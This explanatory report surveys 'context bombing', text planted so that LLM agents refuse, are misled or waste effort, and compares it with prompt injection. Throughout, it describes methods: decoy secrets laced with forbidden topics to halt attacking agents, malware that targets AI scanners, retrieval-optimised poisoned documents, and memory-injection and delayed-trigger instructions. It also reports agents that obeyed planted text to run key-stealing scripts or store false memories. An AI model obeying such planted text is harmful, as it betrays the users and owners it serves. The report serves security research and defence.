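# Context bombing: how planted text stops or misleads LLM agents, and how it differs from prompt injection

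## What context bombing means

Context bombing is the practice of placing text where an AI agent will read it, so that the text's content makes the agent refuse its task, believe something false or waste effort. Tracebit, a security firm that sells decoys for catching intruders, introduced the term "context bomb" in July 2026 for a way of stopping AI systems that break into computer networks, and widened its meaning three months later. The mechanism is older than the term and also works on assistants doing ordinary tasks for their owners.

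### How an agent works

A large language model (LLM) takes a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) as input and produces another as output. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls the input sequence the model's context and defines the context window as the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. The model itself keeps nothing between calls. *Position* (2025), a paper on how language-model agents differ from other agents, describes the model as stateless and explains that a conversation seems continuous only because each new prompt includes text from the earlier exchanges.

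An agent is such a model working in a loop. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, puts together the context, sends it to the model and reads the reply. If the reply contains a request to use a tool (search the web, open a file, make a payment), the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model judges its task done. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, write one round of this loop in two lines:

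Tᵢ = M(Cᵢ; 𝒯)

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ exec(Tᵢ; E)

At round i, the model M reads the context Cᵢ and picks tools Tᵢ from the available set 𝒯. The harness runs those tools in the environment E, which might be a folder of files, a website or a bank's payment system, and adds the results to the context for round i+1. This last step matters most here because it makes the results part of the input to later decisions. A bad document that the agent opens in round three can still affect its choices in round ten, unless the harness has removed it from the context.

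Li and colleagues examined the harnesses of 12 widely used agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and found that they build the model's context from many sources. These include the system prompt, which is the vendor's built-in text about how the agent should behave, and the user's request. Memory files are notes on disk that the agent loads at the start of a session; some apply to everything a user does and others only to one project folder. Skills are short instruction files for particular jobs, and the agent sees only a skill's name and a brief description until it decides to use it. The context also holds descriptions of the available tools, the results those tools return, and the model's earlier replies. Some harnesses add details such as a listing of the project's folders or the messages that programmers attached to recent code changes.

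Retrieved documents are another large part of many agents' context. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents relevant to a query and giving them to the model to use in its answer. For example, when a customer asks a company's help assistant a question, the software searches a collection of manuals and copies the best-matching passages into the context alongside the question. The model then writes an answer from them. This basic procedure doesn't check whether the passages are true.

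All of it reaches the model as one stream of text, but the harness labels each segment with a role, which gives the model some information about where the text came from. OpenAI uses five roles, listed here from most to least trusted: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Anthropic and Google use four, under slightly different names. Li and colleagues explain that the providers train their models to favour the more trusted role when instructions conflict, or when text in a low-trust role calls for a risky operation.

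Models learn in training to prefer instructions from higher roles, but this preference can fail. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that LLMs draw no inherent line between data and instructions, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). The Centre compared the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection, but the Centre thinks the equivalent attack on language models may never have as good a remedy. Better training on roles would also not protect a model from false information, because roles only rank instructions against each other. A wrong figure on a web page is not an instruction and conflicts with nothing the user or the vendor has asked for, so the ranking does not apply.

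### The electricity bill

In an example from *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to "pay my latest electricity bill". The request contains neither an amount nor an account number, so the agent has to find the bill and read both from it before calling its payment tool. If the user had asked it to send 500 dollars to a particular account, the agent could have acted without reading anything else.

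Weng and colleagues call the electricity-bill request a context-dependent task, meaning that the correct next action depends on what the agent reads along the way. They write this as aₜ = π(q, Cₜ), where the action a at step t is a function π of the user's request q and the context Cₜ that the agent has gathered before that step. Because q alone doesn't determine the action, the agent can't pay the bill without relying on some of its contents, so anyone who can alter the bill has some influence over the payment.

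The best-known way to use that influence is prompt injection, which in the narrow sense is an instruction hidden in untrusted text that the model obeys. An injection is direct when the adversary types the instruction into the model's input, as when a visitor tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules. It is indirect when the adversary leaves the instruction in a web page, email or document that someone else's agent later reads. Weng and colleagues describe an indirect injection in which a note hidden on the electricity bill tells the agent to send the same amount to a second account as a service charge. According to Ars Technica's *Hackers can use 9 of the most popular AI tools* (2026), the underlying problem is that models cannot tell their users' legitimate instructions from malicious ones in the material they process. More broadly, "prompt injection" covers any untrusted text that changes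 a model's behaviour against its operator's wishes.

Even without the hidden note, an adversary could change the account number printed on the bill. The document would contain no instructions to the agent, which would read the bill, as it should, and pay the wrong party. The adversary could instead add a paragraph about biological weapons, causing the model's safety training (or a filter run by the company that hosts the model) to halt the task before the bill is paid. A bill could also refer the agent to a corrected statement, which refers it to another, until the agent has spent the user's money on reading and still has no amount to pay. These are all cases of context bombing, and none of them requires the agent to follow an order from the adversary.

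### Where the name comes from

Tracebit came to the idea as a defender. It provides canaries, which are decoy resources, such as a fake password, that alert their owner when someone touches them. In *Context bombs*, a 13 July post on the firm's website, Cox (2026) explains why alerts no longer seemed enough. In earlier tests, Tracebit had ten leading models attack an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing provider. The best of them took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and the canaries gave a defender a head start of roughly eight minutes. That left very little time to notice, understand and contain an attack, so Tracebit wanted a decoy that would also stop it.

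Tracebit's working paper *Context Bombs* (2026) defines a context bomb as "a short piece of text designed to trigger safety guardrails in offensive AI agents". Guardrails are mechanisms, inside the model or at its provider, that make the model refuse to engage with dangerous or forbidden subjects. The attacking agent lists the secrets stored in the account, opens a decoy secret and reads a passage on such a subject. The run then halts, and the decoy alerts the defender. In Tracebit's own tests, the share of runs in which the attacker gained full administrative control fell from 57% to 5%.

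Cox acknowledges that criminals had used the mechanism before. He cites the security company Check Point, which in 2025 reported malware with an embedded message telling any AI tool that the file was harmless, and another company, Socket, which described text written to trigger a model's refusals. In June 2026, Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* relayed an account of spyware that opens with a long comment about nuclear and biological weapons. The computer skips the comment when it runs the program, but an AI scanner that reads the file from the top does not. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, from the same month, analyses a similar sample, whose maker wanted the scanner to refuse at the first lines rather than judge the file clean. The scanner then never reaches the malicious code further down, and the malware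 gets through unexamined.

The victim in those cases is a benign tool doing its owner's work. As of October 2026, apparently no one has called such an attack a context bomb. Cox reserves the term for defense: "We call the defensive version a context bomb." The working paper uses it more loosely. After describing what the malware authors did, Tracebit presents its own work as the first time context bombs have been used "the other way round", which implies that the malware authors' strings were context bombs too. This seems to be the closest that published usage comes to an offensive sense.

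Meanwhile, the defensive meaning of the term kept broadening. The July strings had failed against Qwen, a family of models whose parameters anyone can download and run without a provider's filters. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models*, published on 21 September, describes a replacement that uses a forged instruction to tell the agent to halt, rather than relying on a refusal. In initial tests, it stopped both a Qwen model and a version that others had modified to refuse less. Tracebit acknowledges that this is indirect prompt injection but still calls it a context bomb.

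In October, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) set out to "expand the name" to a family of traps that work through the documents, service responses and apparent attack paths an agent discovers. One trap is a fake security report that labels real targets as decoys so that the attacking agent leaves them alone. Another uses layers of encryption to draw the agent into long code-breaking work. Tracebit, which intends to sell these techniques, reports that nine of them together cut the objectives completed per run by 91%. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, used the wider sense in the trade press. Within four months, Tracebit had used the term for a string that provokes a refusal, an order to stop and a misleading document, so readers need to check the date of a source to know which meaning it uses.

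In this report, context bombing means using planted text to stop or mislead an LLM agent, whoever plants it. This is broader than Tracebit's usage because it includes attacks on benign agents, which researchers study under names such as knowledge poisoning (adding false documents to a collection from which a model retrieves), jamming and adversarial environmental injection. The same term fits attacks on benign agents and defenses against malicious ones because an altered document affects an agent in the same way whether it is paying a bill or stealing from a cloud account, and the agent usually can't tell who altered the document.

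### Terms that sound alike

SecureLayer7's *context flooding* describes the technique as a very long input that buries the guardrails (the safety rules in the prompt) under other text. One remedy it lists is limiting how much untrusted input a model accepts, which would do little against a context bomb, since a context bomb can be a single line. Tracebit wanted strings short enough to fit in a password store or a database column, and strong enough to work after the agent had read tens of thousands of tokens of other material. It says that flooding a model with pages of dubious content was not its goal.

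Context rot is the decline in a model's reasoning as its context grows, and it can happen without an adversary. According to *Context Compaction Theory*, it often makes the output unacceptable well before the context window is full. An agent that has read forty genuine bills may do worse on the forty-first simply because its context is longer.

People use "context poisoning" for two different things. In the accidental sense, the model makes a mistake, the mistake stays in the context, and the model later treats it as fact. Our bill-paying agent might misread 48 dollars as 84, put the wrong figure in its notes and pay from the notes. But PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, applies the phrase to deliberate manipulation, especially of an agent's memory, where the effect can persist. Only the deliberate sense overlaps with context bombing,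 because in the accidental one nobody plants anything.

Prompt injection is the technique closest to context bombing, and several commentators treat context bombs as a kind of prompt injection. Help Net Security calls the technique "old news" and says only its direction is new, and the security blog that reported the spyware covered Tracebit's work under the title *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026). These commentators are right if the term is used broadly. In the narrow sense, prompt injection gives the model an instruction and succeeds when the model obeys. Context bombing needs no instruction, because the text an agent reads can lead it to refuse, make mistakes or waste effort while it keeps to its own task and rules.

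The same planted text can be both a context bomb and a prompt injection. Tracebit found that its forbidden-topic strings often worked better with standard injection techniques added, such as notes addressed to the agent, and its September payload consists only of an order. Other attacks clearly fall outside classic prompt injection. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wrote about an attack on a coding agent, and a reader objected that it was not classic prompt injection because the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website involved. Willison agreed and called it "more of a confused environment attack".

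## How planted text reaches the agent

Planted text can affect an agent only once it enters the agent's context. An adversary must first put the text somewhere the agent might read, and the agent or its software must then select it from the other available text. How hard this is depends mostly on the entry point.

### What an adversary must be able to write

Public web pages require the least access, because anyone can set up a website or post a product review. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) also mentions fake news stories and malicious edits to Wikipedia, and cites a conservative estimate that an adversary could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The planted text still reaches the agent only if the agent visits the page or the company that runs the agent copies the page into a collection.

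Access to shared document collections varies more. An outsider usually can't add a file to a company's internal manuals, so Zou and colleagues suggest that an insider would do it. But an email inbox is also a collection that agents search, and anyone who knows the address can add to it. The adversary may need to plant only one text per query, which was enough to change answers on several datasets in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025).

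An adversary can plant text in a tool result by writing something the tool will fetch, such as a calendar invitation, a file in a code repository or the reference line on a bank transfer. They don't need access to the tool itself, the user's request or the system prompt.

An agent's stored memory is harder to reach directly, and researchers have gradually stopped assuming that an adversary can do so. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) compares three levels of access. AgentPoison (2024) inserts records straight into the memory store. MINJA (2025) only sends queries, as any user could. The paper's own attack, EvoBreak, gives the agent several tasks that each look benign and do harm only in combination. In other attacks, the adversary only has to publish a page that an agent later reads and remembers.

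An attacker can plant text in the messages between agents without having access to them, because one agent can pass on what it has read to the next. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security, 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues planted an email with instructions to run a script that steals private keys. When a single GPT-4o agent handled the inbox, it ran the script in at most 4% of trials. In a team where one agent searched the emails and another ran code, the figure reached 80%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the code-running agent trusted a request from another agent and never saw the email behind it. But they had also adapted the planted text to the team, so the team setup alone may not explain the difference.

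### How retrieval chooses documents

In a RAG system, a component called the retriever chooses the documents. Before anyone asks a question, an embedding model turns each document into a vector, which is a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. When a query arrives, the retriever turns it into a vector as well. It then scores every document by its similarity to the query, most often using the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

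sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The retriever then sorts the documents by score and passes the top k to the model, where k is a small number such as 3 or 5. The score doesn't depend on who wrote the document.

Suppose the bill-paying agent searches its supplier's documents for the account it should pay into, and k is 3. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Let the query's vector be (0.60, 0.80), and let the documents have these invented values:

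| Document | Vector | Similarity | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment guide | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 | 1 | 2 |
| Page of bank details | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 | 2 | 3 |
| Warning about fake account changes | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 | 3 | 4 |
| Price list | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 | 4 | 5 |
| Planted notice of a new account | (0.69, 0.72) | 0.99 | none | 1 |

All the vectors have a length of about 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products. For the planted notice, that is 0.60 × 0.69 + 0.80 × 0.72 = 0.99. Before the adversary adds the notice, the model receives the payment guide, the bank details and the warning. Afterwards it receives the notice, the guide and the bank details. This one document has added a false account number to the context and displaced the warning, which is still in the collection and was the text most likely to cast doubt on that number.

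An attacker can mislead a model just by pushing other documents out of the retrieved results. In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, Wu and Saxena (2025) planted passages that were factually correct and contained no instructions, but took only one side of an open question. The passages filled enough of the top k retrieved results to crowd out other views, and the model's answers shifted towards the attacker's side.

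Zou and colleagues set out two conditions that any planted document has to meet. The retrieval condition requires the document to be among the top k results for the adversary's target question. The generation condition requires it to lead the model to the adversary's chosen answer once it is in the context. These conditions can conflict, because a text that merely repeats the question would have a similarity score close to 1 but contain no false answer. Zou and colleagues meet both conditions by joining two passages, one to match the question and one to carry the false claim. With five such texts per question, they changed most of the answers they targeted. The same reasoning applies to other context bombs, so even a refusal trigger that reliably makes the model refuse has no effect if the retriever never returns it.

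### Whether the retriever returns planted text at all

Chang and colleagues point out that many earlier studies of indirect prompt injection assumed the malicious text would be retrieved. Researchers put the text in the latest email and had the user ask about the latest email, or they searched a collection that contained nothing else. To test retrieval under natural queries, Chang and colleagues used 11 collections of about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents from BEIR, a standard benchmark for search systems. For each collection, they sampled 100 of the benchmark's queries, added one malicious item per query and checked whether it appeared in the top five results.

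The malicious item was an instruction to give a fixed answer, whatever the question. Alone, it never reached the top five results in any of the collections. Copying the user's query in front of the instruction helped, but unevenly. On ArguAna, a collection of debate arguments, it worked only about 20% of the time. Chang and colleagues then used software to search for a short string of tokens that would make the item more similar to the query. With five to ten such tokens, retrieval was nearly perfect on seven of the collections. On harder ones, including ArguAna, about 15 tokens typically raised the retrieval rate above 80%. The attacker needs only ordinary paid access to the embedding model, and the search cost as little as $0.21 per target query.

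The size of the collection made no visible difference to the attack's success, but competition from genuine documents did. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million short passages, the fifth-ranked genuine document had an average similarity to the query of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 when it failed. An attacker should therefore find it easier to poison the results for an obscure question than for one that many good documents already answer.

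These near-perfect rates hold under fairly specific conditions. The adversary optimises each string for one expected query, although rewording the query lowered retrieval by less than 10% on most of the collections. The adversary also needs a good idea of which embedding model the target uses. Strings built with a small Qwen model worked on OpenAI's embedding model only 10% of the time. Chang and colleagues tested only retrieval by vector similarity, not hybrid search, which also matches keywords, or reranking, in which another model scores the results again.

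Retrieval is probably a smaller obstacle for planted text that misinforms than for text that gives orders, so the 0% result may not apply to both. An order to ignore everything and answer "Yes" predictably scores badly against a question about, say, bank accounts, because the two share no subject. A false document about bank accounts would already be on topic. In the one test Chang and colleagues ran with misinformation instead of an order, a two-token string was enough to match the 58% success rate of the *PoisonedRAG* method with a single document.

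### Text that the agent finds by exploring

An agent that explores its environment lists the files in a folder or the secrets in an account and opens the ones that look useful, so it doesn't depend on a retriever. Tracebit's decoys in cloud accounts rely on this behaviour. Whoever plants the text has to choose a plausible name and location, but it doesn't have to outscore millions of other documents. For this kind of agent, the assumption that Chang and colleagues criticise, that the agent will certainly read the text, is often reasonable.

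In trials for *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) planted text in a code repository's README, the file that introduces a project. A user asked each of nine commercial agents to download the repository and read its files. The planted text reached the agents without being optimised for similarity. Because the user asked them to read the files, the trials don't show how often an agent would open a planted file on its own.

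Many agents both search and explore, and they may write their own search queries. When Chang and colleagues gave agents an archive of real emails from the energy company Enron, the agents often reworded the user's question before searching. In one task, this rewording reduced the retrieval rate to 56% for a planted email that began with the user's exact question. Emails with an optimised string still reached the top five search results almost every time.

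### How long the text stays

Planted text normally stays in the agent's working context for the rest of the task. Promptfoo's vulnerability catalogue entry *Persistent Agent Context Injection* explains that this gives an injected instruction a new chance to succeed at each step. *AgentSys* (2026), the research behind the entry, therefore proposes a design that keeps raw tool output out of the main agent's context. Persistence matters less for a refusal trigger, which may work the first time the agent reads it, than for a false account number, which does harm only if it is still in the context when the agent makes the payment.

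Text can also outlast a session if the agent saves it to memory. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a web page could plant an instruction this way in two kinds of memory. One was a sliding window, which keeps the most recent text and discards the oldest, so an ordinary injected instruction eventually disappears. They planted one that sent the agent back to the malicious page before it did anything else, so it picked up a fresh copy each time. The instruction was still in the context in each of more than 20 later rounds.

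The other kind of memory stores separate entries and retrieves the most similar ones. Here the agents first carried out 300 tasks that led them to the malicious page, and stored about 240 copies of the planted text among some 3,000 entries. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that a memory system with simple deduplication would not store the same text hundreds of times. The objection seems strong, but it doesn't affect the sliding-window result.

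In *Zombie Agents*, the planted instruction succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent kept its raw history, but only roughly 3% to 15% of the time when the agent condensed its history into reflections or general lessons. Yang, He and colleagues think that condensing sometimes removes wordy instructions as noise. A false fact might survive better, since a summary is supposed to preserve facts, but they planted only instructions, so they didn't test this.

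MINJA, an attack described in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to planting a false fact. It targets agents whose users all share one memory. The agent stores past queries with its reasoning and retrieves similar ones as worked examples. An adversary asks ordinary questions about patient A, adding a note that A's data is now saved under patient B. The agent follows the note in its reasoning and stores the result. The adversary repeats this with shorter and shorter versions of the note, until the memory contains normal-looking questions about A with reasoning that leads to B. When someone else later asks for A's prescription, the agent retrieves these records and may look up B's data instead.

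In tests of MINJA, an average of 98.2% of the adversary's queries produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of later test queries about the victim led to the malicious reasoning. The adversary's notes partly tell the agent what to do, but the agent's memory keeps only a false claim with reasoning attached, which the agent treats as its own experience. MINJA is therefore closer to context bombing than *Zombie Agents* is.

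The 76.8% figure is probably high for a system in real use. The memories began with four genuine records or none, so the malicious ones had little competition. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical dataset, but stayed above 80% on another medical dataset and a shopping one. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also describes the original settings as largely idealised or controlled. The agents ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

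In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested newer models by planting an instruction in a document that the user shared with an assistant. The instruction was meant to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a particular brand. The attack starts as a prompt injection, but only the false memory remains in later conversations. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about a user's preferences and behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of these, but only 6.5% of the false memories meant to influence actions such as handling files.

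The later effect of a saved memory depended heavily on the subject of the conversation. For queries related to the false memory, the system that selects memories retrieved it 90–98% of the time, and the models then acted on it in 42–89% of cases. For unrelated queries, the system retrieved it only 3–18% of the time.

Pulipaka and colleagues had optimised their planted instruction so that assistants would save the memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a less careful adversary would do worse. The researchers appended an instruction to one tool result and tracked it through five memory systems as an agent worked through a series of tasks. Before any optimisation, four systems stored the instruction in nearly every run and the fifth in 61%. The systems retrieved it in 33–90% of later tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 8–21%. In one run, the memory contained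 the full planted text, but the search returned extracted facts that omitted it.

Planted text had less effect when the agent's memory already held a lot of genuine material. When Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues first loaded about 50 harmless conversations and then gave the agent a mixed series of tasks, it acted on the planted text in at most 5.3% of later tasks. That rate still matters over long use, since in one system 45% of runs included at least one such task.

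### Text that waits for a condition

The planted text in the README trials also told the agent to act only when a certain condition held, such as the user saying thank you. Szczepaniak and colleagues call this an explosive prompt. They compared 896 pairs of planted instructions. Each pair had the same goal and document, but one version told the agent to act immediately and the other told it to wait. Averaged over seven models, the agents carried out 2.4% of the immediate instructions and 16.5% of the delayed ones. Results differed a lot by model. Grok-4.20 never obeyed the immediate version but obeyed the delayed one 34.2% of the time, while two Qwen models stayed at about 2%.

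In the trials with commercial agents, the delayed version succeeded in 43–83% of attempts, compared with at most 3% for the immediate version. There were only 30 attempts per agent. Most of the agents ran on small, fast models, so the leading models of 2026 might behave differently.

Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute the success of delayed instructions to the roles that harnesses assign to text. When the agent first reads the document, the planted instruction is in an untrusted tool result. By the time the user meets its condition by saying thank you, the instruction is part of the conversation history, which the model treats as more trustworthy. In support of this explanation, a model trained specifically to resist injected instructions followed none of the immediate ones but 11.8% of the delayed ones, always after the condition had been met.

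An explosive prompt is an instruction, so it is a prompt injection in the narrow sense. The false memories in *Hidden in Memory* can stay inactive without any stated condition. For example, a made-up preference for one brand of drink stays out of the context while the user asks about other things, and returns when the user shops for drinks.

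## Text that makes the agent refuse

An agent asked to pay an electricity bill can refuse if the bill contains a paragraph about biological weapons, because its guardrails may react to the subject even though the task is harmless. Text planted to provoke this reaction is a refusal trigger. It relies on caution that developers built into the model, so a more cautious model may be easier to stop.

A passing mention of a forbidden subject often isn't enough to make an agent refuse. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may ignore a dangerous question in a retrieved document and answer the user from the other documents. The planted text has to make the model treat the dangerous subject as part of its task.

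### Refusals and blocks

A refusal comes from the model itself, which reads the context and writes a reply declining to continue. A model can respond differently to the same text, so the bill-paying agent might refuse in one run and ignore the strange paragraph in the next.

A block comes from the provider, the company hosting the model, whose filter checks the text and returns an error instead of a reply. The filter can stop a harmless task even when there is no adversary. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did not answer a question about where the television series *Sex and the City* takes place, because the question set off a filter for sexually explicit content. The run Tracebit uses to illustrate its context bombs ends similarly, with DeepSeek's service returning a short notice about risky content after the agent opens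 the decoy secret.

A block by the provider's filter may disappear if someone runs the same model on their own computer. But a refusal comes from the model's training, so it remains wherever the model runs unless someone retrains the model to refuse less.

Refusals and blocks tend to recur while the planted text stays in the context, because the harness resends the whole context at every step. If the agent retries after a block, the filter receives the same planted text and will probably block it again. After a refusal, the context also contains the model's refusal, which may make another one more likely. The agent can recover if the harness removes the bill from the context or starts a new session, but it may then open the same bill again.

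### Tracebit's July 2026 test

Tracebit's July test is the main evidence that a refusal trigger can stop an agent partway through a long task. The firm set up an AWS account with about 300 resources, named and configured to look like a company's production systems. It left in mistakes that opened ten attack paths. On one path, the agent collects credentials from stored secrets, and on another it rewrites a permission policy to make itself an administrator.

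Each agent started with access keys that gave it few privileges. Its instructions were to act as a red teamer (someone who attacks a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses), explore the whole account, be stealthy where possible, and have as much impact as it could without destroying anything.

Tracebit tested five models: Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GLM 5.2, DeepSeek 4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 from Chinese companies. In the baseline runs, the account contained no decoys. In the other runs, Tracebit added one decoy secret containing a context bomb without telling the agents. It scored 152 runs in total, excluding those that failed for unrelated reasons.

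| Result | Model | Runs without a decoy | Runs with a context bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full administrator access | All five | 57% | 5% |
| Full compromise (administrator access and a lasting foothold) | All five | 36% | 1% |
| Any attack path completed | All five | 91% | 15% |
| Full administrator access | Opus 4.8 | 93% | 0% |
| Any attack path completed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 0% |
| Full administrator access | GLM 5.2 | 64% | 6% |
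| Any attack path completed | DeepSeek 4 Pro | 100% | 13% |
| Any attack path completed | Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 22% |

The average number of attack paths completed per run fell from 1.53 to 0.16. Some agents still carried out one or two of the less serious actions, depending on where they looked first, but the serious attacks nearly always required enough exploration for the agent to find the decoy. Even when the context bomb didn't stop a run, no agent completed an attack path without setting off the canary's alert.

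Tracebit had to match the subject of the text to the model. Text about dangerous biological topics stopped Opus and Gemini, which were the strongest attackers in the baseline runs. Chinese-language text about subjects politically sensitive in China worked best on the Chinese models. Kimi was the least effective at gaining administrator access and also the least affected by the context bombs.

Tracebit used the Chinese models through Chinese providers, so it's hard to tell how much of the effect came from the models and how much from the providers' filters. The same models might continue the attack if another company hosted them.

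Opus's 0% success rate shows a large effect but doesn't prove complete protection. If the 152 runs were split evenly, each model had about 15 runs in each condition. An agent that fails all 15 could still have a true success rate as high as 18% (at the 95% confidence level).

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the decoy's text from the effect of the decoy itself, because the baseline account contained no decoy. In Tracebit's earlier tests, agents warned about possible deception were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes, so an agent that recognised the decoy might have held back regardless of the text. This probably doesn't explain a fall from 93% to 0%, but a baseline account containing a decoy with harmless text would have tested for it.

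### Why most strings fail during an attack

Tracebit discarded most of the strings it tried. It found that strings that make a model refuse when sent alone mostly fail during an attack, a problem it calls dilution. A forbidden string sent alone is most of what the model sees, but an attacking agent has usually accumulated tens of thousands of tokens before it opens the decoy.

To find strings that still worked, Tracebit built a smaller simulated account and gave an agent routine maintenance tasks that would lead it to the strings. Tracebit then used the best candidates in the full test.

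Tracebit added prompt-injection wording to many strings. Some additions marked the text as urgent or addressed the agent, and others imitated the formatting that separates instructions from data. The most effective addition varied by model, and Tracebit doesn't give a figure for the improvement. These additions probably help by drawing the model's attention from its task to the forbidden subject.

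### Limits of the test

Tracebit sells canaries and offers context bombs as an option in its product, so it has a commercial interest in good results. No independent replication seems to have appeared as of October 2026. Help Net Security reported Tracebit's figures without repeating the test, and Tracebit itself ran the October test, which covered seven models and a wider range of traps. Tracebit has published its strings, so other researchers could check them.

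The July test didn't include OpenAI models, models with their guardrails removed, or Anthropic's Fable, whose guardrails prevented Tracebit from running the test.

The best-known objection to the method concerns these modified models. Security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in August 2026 that "this only works against agents that have guardrails". He expects more attackers to use models without guardrails as more people run models locally. Tracebit's later work supports him on refusal triggers, since its September replacement for such models uses an order to stop instead of a forbidden subject. But refusal triggers can still be useful while attackers rely on hosted models. Tracebit cites a June 2026 Anthropic report that attackers were using Anthropic's models through Claude Code.

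A reader of Schneier's blog predicted that even attackers using hosted models would soon notice that their runs had stopped, look at the logs and filter out the text. Tracebit accepts that attackers will adapt and doesn't claim that context bombs will stop every attack.

A context bomb could also stop the owner's agents. To avoid this, Tracebit suggests using strings that target models the owner doesn't use. It also argues that an agent fixing a fault usually reads one particular secret, whereas an attacker is more likely to open them all. This seems reasonable for troubleshooting, but an agent that audits every secret in the account would read the decoy too. Tracebit also screened for strings that worked on agents doing routine maintenance, so the ones it kept should be good at stopping harmless work as well.

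### Malware that targets AI scanners

Tracebit cites two malware cases as its inspiration, but only Socket's involves a refusal trigger. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the other, a file that someone anonymously uploaded to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal in early June 2025. It contained an instruction for AI models to report that they had found no malware, which works only if the model obeys. Check Point Research tested it on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both models ignored the instruction and continued their analysis. The program looked unfinished and may have been an experiment.

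Besides the case that Tracebit cites, Socket has described a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, that combined comments meant to trigger safety refusals with prompt injection and a large amount of extra text.

According to the account of spyware that Schneier on Security relayed in June 2026, scanners are vulnerable to such text if they pass the beginning of a file to a language model without clearly marking it as untrusted data. Forbidden text doesn't defeat older methods, such as searching the file for known patterns or watching how the program behaves, so it mainly threatens scanners that rely on a language model for the first decision.

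### Jamming a question-answering system

Academic researchers have studied the same mechanism in RAG systems that answer questions. Shafran and colleagues developed an attack called jamming, in which an adversary adds one "blocker" document to the collection to stop the system from answering a particular question. A restaurant owner might use a blocker to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary. Jamming can be harder to notice than an attack that produces a wrong answer, because a refusal gives users no claim to check and they are used to seeing models refuse.

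A blocker document has two parts. The first is a copy of the question the adversary expects the user to ask, which in the tests got the document into the top five results more than 97% of the time. The second part prevents an answer. Software generates it by starting with 50 meaningless tokens and trying replacements for one token at a time, keeping the one that brings the system's reply closest to a chosen refusal. That refusal might mention missing information, a safety risk or a risk of misleading the user. The resulting text doesn't rely on instructions to the model.

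Shafran and colleagues counted a question as jammed if the system answered it before they added the blocker but not afterwards. They tested six small open models from 2023 and 2024 on questions from two large collections, and jammed 28–73% of the questions, depending on the model and setting. They also tried a blocker that simply ordered the model to refuse. It worked better in some settings, jamming up to 90% of the questions, but jammed as few as 5% in others.

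The attack was much weaker when the adversary couldn't tune the blocker to the target model. Blockers made for one of the six models jammed at most 19% of questions on another. The researchers also built blockers directly against three larger commercial models, using ten questions for each, and these jammed three questions on GPT-4o mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o. Ten questions are too few for a reliable estimate, and all three models date from 2024.

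Models with higher scores on an existing safety benchmark tended to be easier to jam. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the benchmark partly measures a model's reluctance to give unsafe answers, which jamming exploits. Their test system also instructed the models to reply "I don't know" when they couldn't answer, which may have made refusals more likely.

### Forbidden questions in a document collection

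Suo and colleagues' attack, MutedRAG, uses forbidden subjects, as Tracebit's July strings do. Each planted text contains the question the user is expected to ask, followed by a dangerous question and wording that directs the model to the dangerous one. The model refuses that question and leaves the user's question unanswered.

Suo and colleagues planted one text for each of 4,232 target questions in HotpotQA, a set of questions with a collection of 5.2 million Wikipedia texts. The planted texts made up only 0.081% of the collection, mostly because the collection is so large. The attack stopped the system from answering 65–97% of the target questions, depending on the model, and 79% with GPT-4. On two other collections, the range was 25–69%, and GPT-4 was the most resistant of the eight models, all of which date from 2024 or earlier.

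An adversary who knows the retriever's internal parameters can use fewer texts, because one text can cover several similar questions. With this knowledge, Suo and colleagues blocked 73–95% of the answers to the same HotpotQA questions using only 785 texts.

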